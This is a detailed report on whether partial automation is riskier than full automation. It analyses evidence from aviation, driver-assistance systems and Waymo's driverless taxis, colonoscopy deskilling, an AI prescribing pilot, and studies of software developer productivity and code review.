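Automation doesn't explain all of the improvement in safety, because engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control and pilot training improved over the same period. But the record does rule out a simple reading of Air France 447, because any accidents caused by automation making pilots worse at handling emergencies have been too few to cancel out the other gains. This is consistent with the lumberjack effect if failures are rare, as in the second row of the invented example.

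The airline safety record is a weaker guide to partial automation outside aviation. Airlines pay for regular simulator training, and investigators publish detailed accident reports. A company that gives its staff an AI system may have neither. The record also can't show whether planes without pilots would be safer still, because airlines don't carry passengers in them.

### Whether imperfect automation is a first step

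Autor and Manyika argue that imperfect automation is not a first step towards perfect automation, any more than jumping halfway across a canyon is a first step towards clearing it. Until AI can do a whole job, they want developers to build tools that help experts rather than try to replace them.

They reason that a tool designed to replace an expert doesn't have to explain its output or keep the expert in practice. If the tool proves unreliable, the employer has to keep the expert as a backup, a role the tool has made harder. They prefer tools like the head-up display, which projects flight data onto a screen in the pilot's line of sight. If it fails during a landing, the pilot's hands are already on the controls.

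This is good advice for any system that relies on a person to prevent disaster. It also fits the laboratory finding that people take over less well from automation that chooses actions than from automation that only provides information. The essay's own evidence is weaker. Autor and Manyika report that planes suffer fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with head-up displays than when they use automatic landing. But pilots may use the two systems in different weather or on different runways, which could explain some of the difference.

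The canyon comparison works less well as a prediction about technology. Someone who jumps halfway across a canyon doesn't get a second try, while a company with an imperfect product can earn money from it, study its failures and sell a better version. Lifts, which Autor and Manyika themselves use as an example of automation that works, needed human operators before they became fully automatic.

Autor and Manyika give the example of General Motors, which opened a highly automated factory in Michigan in 1984. Robots there tried to fit Buick bumpers to Cadillacs and spray-painted one another, and the company closed the factory in 1992. The attempt failed, but they acknowledge that robotics has advanced a great deal since, so an imperfect system can be a bad investment for its first owner and still be a step towards one that works.

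The argument also depends on when AI will be ready for full automation. Autor and Manyika expected that it wouldn't be ready for most of the next decade, though they allow that AI may eventually diagnose better alone. When their essay appeared, Microsoft's system had already far outperformed doctors on simulated cases, and it did so again in the 2026 study. Diagnosis is only part of a doctor's job, but these results make the forecast look too cautious for some expert tasks.

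Keeping people more involved also has a drawback, because people in the laboratory did better with more automation as long as it worked. In the invented example, choosing less automation prevents 140 accidents per million tasks if the system fails once in 1,000 tasks, but causes 40 extra accidents per million if it fails once in 10,000. Autor and Manyika's advice therefore makes the most sense for AI that still fails often.

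## Road safety with driver assistance and with driverless cars

Conventional cars, cars that partly drive themselves under a person's supervision and driverless cars now share the streets of several American cities, so there are crash records for all three levels of automation. Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Systems that steer while the driver watches have shown no clear safety benefit, but crash statistics don't show that they make driving more dangerous.

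### What a supervising driver has to do

Most partial automation on sale today is Level 2, so the driver has to watch the road throughout and be ready to take over at any moment. Manufacturers differ on whether drivers must also keep their hands on the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, surveyed 1,260 owners of vehicles with these systems. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, the Nissan and Tesla systems required hands on the wheel, while Ford's and General Motors' allowed hands-free driving under certain conditions.

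In *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, Casner, Hutchins and Norman (2016) warned that partial automation gives drivers a false sense of security. Like Bainbridge, they doubted that people can stay alert for long when nothing happens. In his own summary of the article, Norman (2016) argues that the move to full automation is most dangerous when the job is mostly automated, and he thought cars had already reached that point.

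Norman says a driver needs at least ten seconds to notice that something is wrong and work out what it is. At 60 mph, a car travels nearly 900 feet in that time. Airline pilots can take minutes to understand a fault, but at cruising altitude they usually have that long. A driver who is already watching the road can brake for a stopped car in much less than ten seconds, so the danger depends on how often drivers stop watching.

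One of the article's examples was wrong. It described the crew of an Airbus A320 struggling to take control from the automation before a crash in 1988. Norman later withdrew this account because the captain had deliberately flown too low and too slowly at an air show. The article's argument about drivers doesn't depend on this example.

Norman compares supervised cars with better cars that come later. Removing the driver from a Level 2 car would make it far more dangerous, because the system can't handle many ordinary traffic situations.

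Das and Mostafa (2026) also conclude in *From Assistance to Autonomy* that risk peaks at Levels 2 and 3, where drivers tire of supervising and take over late. They draw on theories of human behaviour, 101 documents and four case studies. Such a review can explain why risk might peak, but measuring the peak would require comparable crash rates for each level, and Level 3 cars are still too rare to provide much crash data.

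### Emergency braking and continuous steering

Automatic emergency braking reverses the roles of driver and machine. The person drives while the system monitors, without lapses from boredom, and acts only when a crash is imminent.

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organisation, compares insurance claims for cars with and without a particular feature. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) gives HLDI's results for Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023. Cars with emergency braking alone had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Cars with the largest bundle of features had 39% fewer. That bundle included adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, but not continuous steering. The most noticeable gains came from adding braking for pedestrians and automatic braking in reverse. The larger bundles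 came on newer cars, so part of the improvement probably came from better versions of the older features.

Continuous steering did not measurably reduce claims in HLDI's earlier studies of Nissans and BMWs, which IIHS (2024) summarises. Nissan Rogues with emergency braking had 8% fewer property damage claims than those without it, and neither adaptive cruise control nor steering reduced claims further. Claims for BMWs were 13% lower with emergency braking and 25% lower when adaptive cruise control was added, but steering brought no significant further reduction. The larger reduction may not be due to the cruise control, because BMWs that had it also had better emergency braking.

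Insurance claims include many low-speed bumps in car parks, which could hide a benefit on faster roads. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system*, therefore examined police reports from 17 states for the same vehicles. She counted only the crashes that partial automation might prevent, and compared cars that had it with cars that had only the relevant crash-avoidance feature. These are the results for the Nissan Rogue:

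| Type of crash | Difference on freeways and similar roads | Difference on roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Running into the car ahead | 26% fewer | 43% fewer |
| Drifting out of the lane | 25% fewer | 31% fewer |

Something about the cars or their owners other than partial automation probably explains much of the one-quarter difference in these crashes on freeways, because the differences were even larger on slow roads, where drivers seldom use partial automation. Better headlights may be part of the explanation. Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have them, and the difference in lane-departure crashes was greatest in the dark. BMWs with partial automation had 11% fewer lane-departure crashes on freeways, a difference that could be due to chance.

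Cicchino concludes that there is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Her results don't rule out harm, because she knew which cars had the system but not when drivers had it on. She cites a trial in which drivers used Volvo's system for only 8% to 20% of their freeway miles, depending on the version. If a system doubled the crash risk while it was on, and drivers used it for 10% of their miles, their overall crash rate would rise by only 10%. The plausible range for the BMWs, from 32% fewer crashes to 17% more, includes a rise of that size, so the study could easily have missed it. The study also covers early systems, and newer ones may be better or worse.

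Two fatal crashes in 2024 fit Norman's warning. Ford Mustang Mach-Es with the BlueCruise system switched on hit stationary vehicles at highway speed in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. According to Collision Repair Mag's *ADAS Oversight*, neither the drivers nor the systems braked or steered just before impact. The NTSB (2026), the US transport accident investigator, concluded that overreliance on BlueCruise contributed to both crashes. But it also found that the Philadelphia driver had drunk alcohol and was probably using a phone, so that driver might have crashed in an ordinary car too.

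The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is also investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which needs supervision despite its name. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that the agency stepped up this investigation after a series of crashes. Companies must report crashes involving such systems to NHTSA, but calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven with the system on.

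### The record of driverless taxis

By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no one in the driver's seat in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance, based on police reports and mileage data from the same areas. The comparison leaves out freeways and includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

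| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, only one vehicle involved | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

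Rear-end crashes show the smallest improvement and make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A Waymo car can avoid hitting the car ahead, but it has less control over whether another driver hits it from behind.

An independent study for IIHS, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found a smaller but still large advantage. It covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, though this difference could be due to chance.

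Most driverless-car companies don't publish enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers'. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, while human drivers struck and were struck equally often. Jang's method can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often overall.

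The safety record of driverless cars is mainly Waymo's. General Motors' Cruise, a former rival, stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars that met their standard, but couldn't calculate a crash rate without mileage data.

### Whether the comparison is fair

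For most of the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, companies had to report almost any contact, whereas people report only about half of all crashes. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. These judgements are subjective, but modest errors wouldn't change the conclusion that driverless Waymo cars had a lower crash rate than human drivers. Of the 372 incidents involving those cars, 64 counted towards Waymo's crash rate, and about 203 would have had to count for it to equal the human one.

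The choice of roads matters more. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its taxis drive most. Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes from the whole urban area. Waymo's injury crash rate in the city is 90% lower than human drivers' in its own comparison and 76% lower in Teoh and colleagues'. For crashes of all severities, Teoh and colleagues found a difference of only 35%. Waymo's weighting is sensible because busy streets are more dangerous, but it also makes the advantage look larger.

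Neither comparison covers freeways or snowy cities, or adjusts for the time of day. The lack of a time adjustment may make Waymo look less safe than it is if its taxis drive more at night, when human crash rates are higher.

Waymo's cars have had fewer insurance claims than human drivers, and the age of the cars explains little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern driver assistance.

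Crashes of driverless cars injure people less often partly because many of the cars are empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. Crashes in which an airbag inflated were also 82% rarer for Waymo, but empty cars can't explain that difference, because airbags inflate in them too.

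All these studies depend to some extent on what companies disclose. Waymo wrote its own comparison and took part in the insurance study. Teoh and colleagues are independent, but they relied on Waymo's mileage figures and on the companies' descriptions of crashes. Jang found signs that such descriptions favour the companies. In 26 crashes, the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, according to the recorded points of contact. An AI model reading the companies' descriptions identified only seven of these correctly. Teoh and colleagues used the descriptions to judge which vehicle struck the other, so the 91% reduction in striking other cars may be too high.

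There is also too little evidence to compare death rates. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for fatal crashes because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically reliable one. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, drivers would have roughly one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so Waymo's record of none over that distance is only weak evidence that its cars have a lower rate.

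Waymo's driverless cars can request help from a remote worker in unusual situations, so a strict definition would count those trips as partial automation. But the remote worker's job is quite different from a Level 2 driver's. The car detects that it needs help and alerts the worker, so the worker doesn't have to watch for hours and then react within a second or two.

### When people and automation share the road

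Risk could also peak because human drivers and driverless cars misread one another. The transport newsletter Changing Lanes argues that roads will be most dangerous when half of the traffic is automated, counting supervised cars as well as driverless ones. People negotiate with gestures and by edging forward, while driverless cars follow strict rules and wait. Changing Lanes argues that this clash will be worst when neither style dominates, and that drivers who have lost practice will add to the danger. It supports this with imagined scenes rather than crash data.

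A simple model shows what would have to be true. If cars meet at random and a share *s* of them are automated, the average car's risk of a two-vehicle crash is

(1 − *s*)² × *H* + 2*s*(1 − *s*) × *M* + *s*² × *A*,

where *H* is the risk when two human drivers meet, *M* is the risk when a human driver meets an automated car, and *A* is the risk when two automated cars meet. Mixed encounters are most common when *s* is one half. But total risk rises at first only if *M* is greater than *H*, meaning that a human driver is more dangerous to an automated car than to another human driver, or the reverse.

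In the table, *H* is 100. The first column of results is based on Teoh and colleagues' finding that Waymo's cars had 64% fewer two-vehicle crashes than human drivers, and on the assumption that two automated cars are no safer together than a mixed pair. The other two columns use invented figures.

| Share of cars automated | *M* = 36, *A* = 36 | *M* = 120, *A* = 20 | *M* = 200, *A* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
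| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 72 | 103 | 133 |
| 50% | 52 | 90 | 130 |
| 75% | 40 | 63 | 93 |
| 100% | 36 | 20 | 20 |

With Waymo's record, risk keeps falling as the share of automated cars rises. With the invented figures, risk peaks when 17% of cars are automated in one case and 36% in the other. In this model, the peak comes at 50% only if fully automated traffic is as dangerous as fully human traffic. If fully automated traffic is safer, any peak comes below 50%.

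Differences in reaction time and following distance could make encounters between automated and human-driven cars more dangerous. At 60 mph, a person who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 132 feet before braking, while a system that takes 0.3 seconds travels 26 feet. An automated car could safely follow 50 feet behind a car that brakes equally hard, but a person following that closely would hit the car in front. People might also run into automated cars that brake when a human driver wouldn't. In a simulation that added only these dangers, crashes would peak when about half of cars were automated. If the automated cars also avoided the crashes that people now cause, the peak would come at a lower share or disappear.

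Waymo's small improvement in rear-end crashes suggests that human reactions limit the benefit. Still, other drivers don't seem to hit Waymo's cars more often than they hit one another.

This evidence comes from roads with very few driverless cars. Changing Lanes puts Waymo's 500,000 weekly trips at about 0.01% of American car trips. As driverless cars become common, people may learn to cut in front of them, which would raise *M*. *M* would have to nearly triple from Waymo's current level before mixing driverless and human-driven cars made two-vehicle crashes more frequent. Waymo's figures also exclude crashes in which its car isn't touched, such as when two drivers collide while trying to get round a stopped Waymo taxi.

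The claim about 50% is therefore untested at that share, and the crash record so far is evidence against it. This matters because Changing Lanes suggests moving quickly through the middle stage, keeping automated and human traffic apart, or capping automation below 50%. If the first column is right, a 30% cap would keep risk at 67 when it could fall to 36.

Teoh and colleagues also point out that robotaxis drive many miles with nobody inside, and this extra traffic could offset some of the benefit. At Waymo's current injury crash rate, injury crashes would increase only if its taxis drove more than five miles for every mile of human driving they replaced.

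### Skipping the supervised stage

The insurance study is the closest thing to a direct comparison of partial and full automation on the road. Waymo had far fewer claims than people driving recent cars with driver assistance, though only some of those cars would have had continuous steering assistance, and their drivers would have used it only part of the time. The result supports the view that supervised cars are riskier than a more capable system driving alone.

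Waymo used test drivers but did not sell a supervised system to the public. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that met Teoh and colleagues' standard, 25 happened outside driverless operation. Waymo publishes mileage only for driverless operation, so its figures can't be used to compare how well the same software does with and without a test driver. That comparison would be the most useful one for deciding when to remove the supervisor.

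A company can avoid releasing a supervised product without waiting for perfect automation. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation model in which releasing driverless cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument holds only if the cars are already safer than human drivers, which no company can show without a careful testing stage.

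Other kinds of work may lack the features that made this route possible. Waymo could start in a few cities without snow and keep its cars off freeways. A driverless car can often stop when it meets a situation it can't handle, and most serious mistakes are obvious at once. A diagnostic AI has to pass the cases it can't handle to a doctor, which brings back partial automation, and a cancer it misses may go undetected for years.

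Supervision may also work better where people have more time to act than drivers do. Emergency braking may be a better guide to other fields, because it improves safety by having the machine check the person. AI can do the same in breast screening by flagging possible cancers that a radiologist has missed.

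## Results from medicine, software and other workplaces

People who use AI at work usually produce more than they did without it, but the gain in finished work is much smaller than the gain in the step that AI speeds up. It is less clear whether the work also becomes riskier. In one study, after doctors had started using AI, they found fewer growths when working without it than they had before. Programmers at one company now check a smaller share of their code. Few of these studies include AI working alone, so most compare partial automation only with no automation.

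### Skill loss in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video, supporting the doctor much as emergency braking supports a driver. But doctors who get used to the marks may search less well without them.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI's help. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*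 also gives the result for examinations with AI.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points in unaided detection is statistically significant, with a likely range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, with 0.062 found per examination before and 0.063 after. Advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half in their detection.

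The last row of the table has two possible explanations. One is that using AI made the doctors search less carefully. In that case, the system didn't fully make up for the harm, because doctors with AI found adenomas in a slightly smaller share of patients than they had earlier without it, though that difference could be due to chance. The other is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered both later figures without any loss of skill. The study can't rule this out because it had no centres that went without AI throughout.

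Zhou also notes that the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and that it is unclear whether chance alone decided which later patients had no AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the result as an early signal and lists the season, the mix of patients and trends over time as other possible causes. But one known difference between the patients should have raised detection, since women, who have fewer adenomas, made up 62% of the earlier group and 55% of the later one. Adjusting for such differences made the estimated fall in detection slightly larger.

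A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

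| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection changed significantly from the first phase to the last. For the experienced doctors, the change was likely between a fall of about five points and a rise of about two, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it. They may have largely ignored it, in which case they would not have come to depend on it. The less experienced group's result is hard to interpret because those doctors had well over a year of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss.

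Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland was temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), is evidence against this explanation. It followed doctors at one hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms. These doctors were also still using AI, but their unaided detection did not decline. The study lasted three years, though, so ordinary learning could again have hidden a loss.

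Even if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, that loss might be worth accepting if the AI is nearly always on. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. If AI raises the detection rate by eight percentage points when it is on, and reliance on it lowers the rate by six when it is off, a clinic finds more adenomas overall as long as it uses AI in more than 43% of examinations. Budzyń and colleagues say some doctors in the trials' unaided groups may already have become worse through using AI. If so, the eight-point gain is an overestimate.

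### Screening compared with open-ended diagnosis

So far, AI has helped doctors more when it points to something they can look at than when they have to weigh a whole diagnosis. In the MASAI breast screening trial, radiologists caught more cancers with AI than without it. Sánchez reports that AI also cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%.

Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors made almost no use of its advantage. One trial with written cases and an old model can't settle how doctors work with today's AI, but its result matches those of the experiments in which people gave a strong AI too little weight.

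### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing a gradual move from partial to nearly full automation, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). Since 5 October, Nolla Health's AI has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample, so prescribing is fully automated for later patients outside the sample.

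The checks can reveal less when errors are rarer. The table shows the chance that the checked prescriptions include at least one error, assuming errors are independent. The weekly sample of 20 is hypothetical.

| True error rate | First 100 patients | First 500 patients | 20 in one week | 20 a week for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Over 99.9% | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% | 18% | Over 99.9% |
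| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 2% | 65% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 0.2% | 10% |

A physician can recognize an AI that makes frequent mistakes within the first 100 patients. But even if the physician finds no errors in 500 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably go unnoticed for years.

The weekly sample measures errors but prevents few of them. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a week and the physician checks 20, 49 of every 50 errors fall outside the sample. If a software update raised the error rate to 5%, three weeks of sampling would have a 95% chance of including at least one error, but by then the AI would have issued about 150 wrong prescriptions.

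These calculations also assume that the physician recognises every error. If the physician notices only half of them, a sample of 20 is no more informative than a perfect check of ten. Some errors won't be visible in the record, for example when a patient forgets to mention an allergy. Following up with patients would catch some of these.

This level of checking seems reasonable for acne creams because most mistakes should be minor and reversible. It would be far too weak for a drug that could kill one patient in 10,000 if the AI prescribed it wrongly. To learn whether the AI is riskier than doctors, Utah would also have to review a sample of doctors' acne prescriptions in the same way.

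### Developers who were slower with AI

Software developers provide the clearest case of AI slowing people down, though the result is now out of date. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In the trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in large projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI.

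The developers did not realize that AI had slowed them down. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took them about 119 minutes with it, but they thought it had taken 80. A firm that relied on their impressions would have paid for a tool that made them slower.

Using the AI was optional, so a developer who judged it correctly and cared only about speed would have been at least as fast with it as without it. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Some also said working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted slower work because it was easier.

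METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI. METR (2026) estimates that ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and that 47 new ones took 4% less. Both results could be due to chance. They probably also understate the benefit, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 but considers its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

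### More code and less checking

By 2026 some companies were getting much more code from each developer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief ordered a doubling of output in June 2025. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the changes got larger.

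AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer before and after they started using AI, and with coworkers in the same month, they attributed a 46% rise to it. They consider even this estimate uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But somebody has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and people were looking less closely. The number of pull requests across the company more than tripled, while the number of reviewers rose by half.

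| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of changes with no human review grew roughly ninefold. People also commented on about two-thirds more changes, so they did more checking in total but checked a smaller share of the work. Catalini and colleagues predict this pattern when AI output outgrows the time people have to check it. The data don't show whether more serious faults got through, because they don't cover security holes, outages or code that becomes hard to maintain.

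*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For "fleet operators", the contributors with the most automated work, the rate fell below 30%. In early 2024, before AI agents were in use, these contributors already got reviews on only about half of their changes, so AI explains only part of the gap.

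Writing more code also doesn't mean finishing much more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They compared developers who adopted AI with similarly active ones from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work independently.

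| Measure | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favour is that people still have to review code and prepare releases, and that more code is a poor substitute for this work. As in O-ring automation, the human steps hold back the rest. A simplified, one-stage version of their model, with equal weights and their estimate of how poorly code and human effort replace each other, is

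output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

If code rises from 1 to 2.8 while human effort stays at 1, output rises to 1.24, and more code cannot raise it above 1.26. If human effort also rises to 1.5, output reaches 1.80. A firm in this position would gain more from extra reviewers, or from AI that makes reviewing easier, than from AI that writes code faster.

More releases don't guarantee more revenue either. In a study of four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but people's total use of new apps did not. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, where the benefit could be larger.

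### The productivity J-curve

The early loss in a productivity J-curve comes from training staff, reorganising work and buying equipment, which all take time and money before they produce anything.

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 and found that American manufacturers that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable at first. These firms also accumulated half-finished goods, invested in robots and cut staff. Older businesses suffered most, and about a third of their losses came from abandoning established ways of managing production. Among firms that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster.

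That last condition makes the later gain look better than it may be. If ten equal plants adopt AI, three close and the other seven grow by 20%, the survivors look successful even though the group's total output has fallen by 16%. (These figures are invented.)

Newer data from He and colleagues show that the gains from AI took time to grow, but output did not fall first. Developers produced about 12% more pull requests as soon as they started using AI. Their output was about 1.5 times its original level after three months and twice its original level after nine. Pull request counts leave out costs, and the company's spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. As with the manufacturers, age mattered. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

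### Adjustment costs and poor teamwork

A firm's early losses after adopting AI can come from adjustment costs or from poor teamwork between people and AI. Adjustment costs end once the firm has reorganised, and a firm that moved straight to full automation would face many of them too. Poor teamwork keeps causing losses for as long as people misjudge the AI or spend more time checking it than it saves. Only the losses from poor teamwork are therefore evidence against sharing the work with AI.

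Suppose adjusting to AI reduces a firm's output by ten units a month for six months, after which AI adds five units a month. The firm breaks even after 18 months. If poor teamwork reduces the later gain to two units a month, it breaks even only after three years. The adjustment losses can also recur indefinitely if the technology keeps changing. A firm that had to start again with a new AI every 12 months would lose a net 30 units a year and never break even.

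The slowdown in METR's first trial looks more like poor teamwork than an adjustment cost. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement during the developers' first 30 to 50 hours with the main AI tool, and AI slowed developers who already knew the tool by about as much as the others. But 50 hours is little more than a week of full-time work, and the developers in He and colleagues' study kept improving for months. The manufacturers' problems with inventories and management look more like adjustment costs, though the study of those manufacturers didn't test how well workers and AI made decisions together.

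Gains from better AI can also be mistaken for gains from workers adjusting to it. Three new models came out while He and colleagues were collecting data, so they couldn't separate the effect of the models from the effect of practice. METR's ten returning developers likewise had more experience and better tools. A firm could separate the two effects by comparing new and experienced users of the same AI in the same month. Randomly choosing who starts first would help here too, because the keenest staff otherwise tend to start first.

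### A catalogue of imagined risks

In August 2026, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues published *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, a catalogue of what could go wrong when AI agents assist or replace workers. They used the AI model GPT-4o mini to generate 8,356 hypothetical risk scenarios from descriptions of 2,078 job tasks. Of the 1,782 scenarios about capability erosion, in which workers lose skills or stop checking the AI, 97% involved an agent that assists a worker instead of replacing one.

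The 97% is a share of AI-written scenarios, not of real incidents. La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading their counts as estimates of how often the risks occur in real workplaces. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of a sample of the scenarios at 4 out of 5 on average, but plausible scenarios can still be rare.

The figure also follows partly from the definitions. In about 80% of the capability-erosion scenarios, people stop questioning or overseeing the AI's work, which can hardly happen if nobody was supervising it. Workers replaced by AI also lose practice, perhaps faster, but their employer no longer depends on their skill.

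| Type of scenario | Number | Share in which AI assists a worker | Share rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous actions by the AI | 2,558 | 69% | 88% |
| Capability erosion | 1,782 | 97% | 21% |
| Operational failures | 744 | 17% | 60% |
| Financial losses | 485 | 9% | 70% |
| Physical risks | 467 | 32% | 91% |

About 57% of scenarios in the whole catalogue involve assistance. Excluding capability erosion, the share is about 47%, an almost even split between assisting and replacing workers. The catalogue therefore doesn't support a general claim that partial automation is riskier. Supporting that claim would require data on the number of real incidents per task under each arrangement.

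Incident records will probably miss gradual skill loss, since nobody files a report when a colleague becomes slightly less attentive. To detect it, employers have to test staff without AI occasionally. The Polish centres could run such tests because they switched the AI off on some days.

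## Forecasts of how long the interim phase will last

People often keep sharing a task with machines long after the machines can do it alone, so the length of the interim phase depends on costs, habits and laws as well as how good AI is. Past interim phases have lasted from about a decade to most of a century. Some forecasters expect a much shorter one in AI research, where they think AI could replace the best human researchers as early as 2027.

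### Human, cyborg and AI periods

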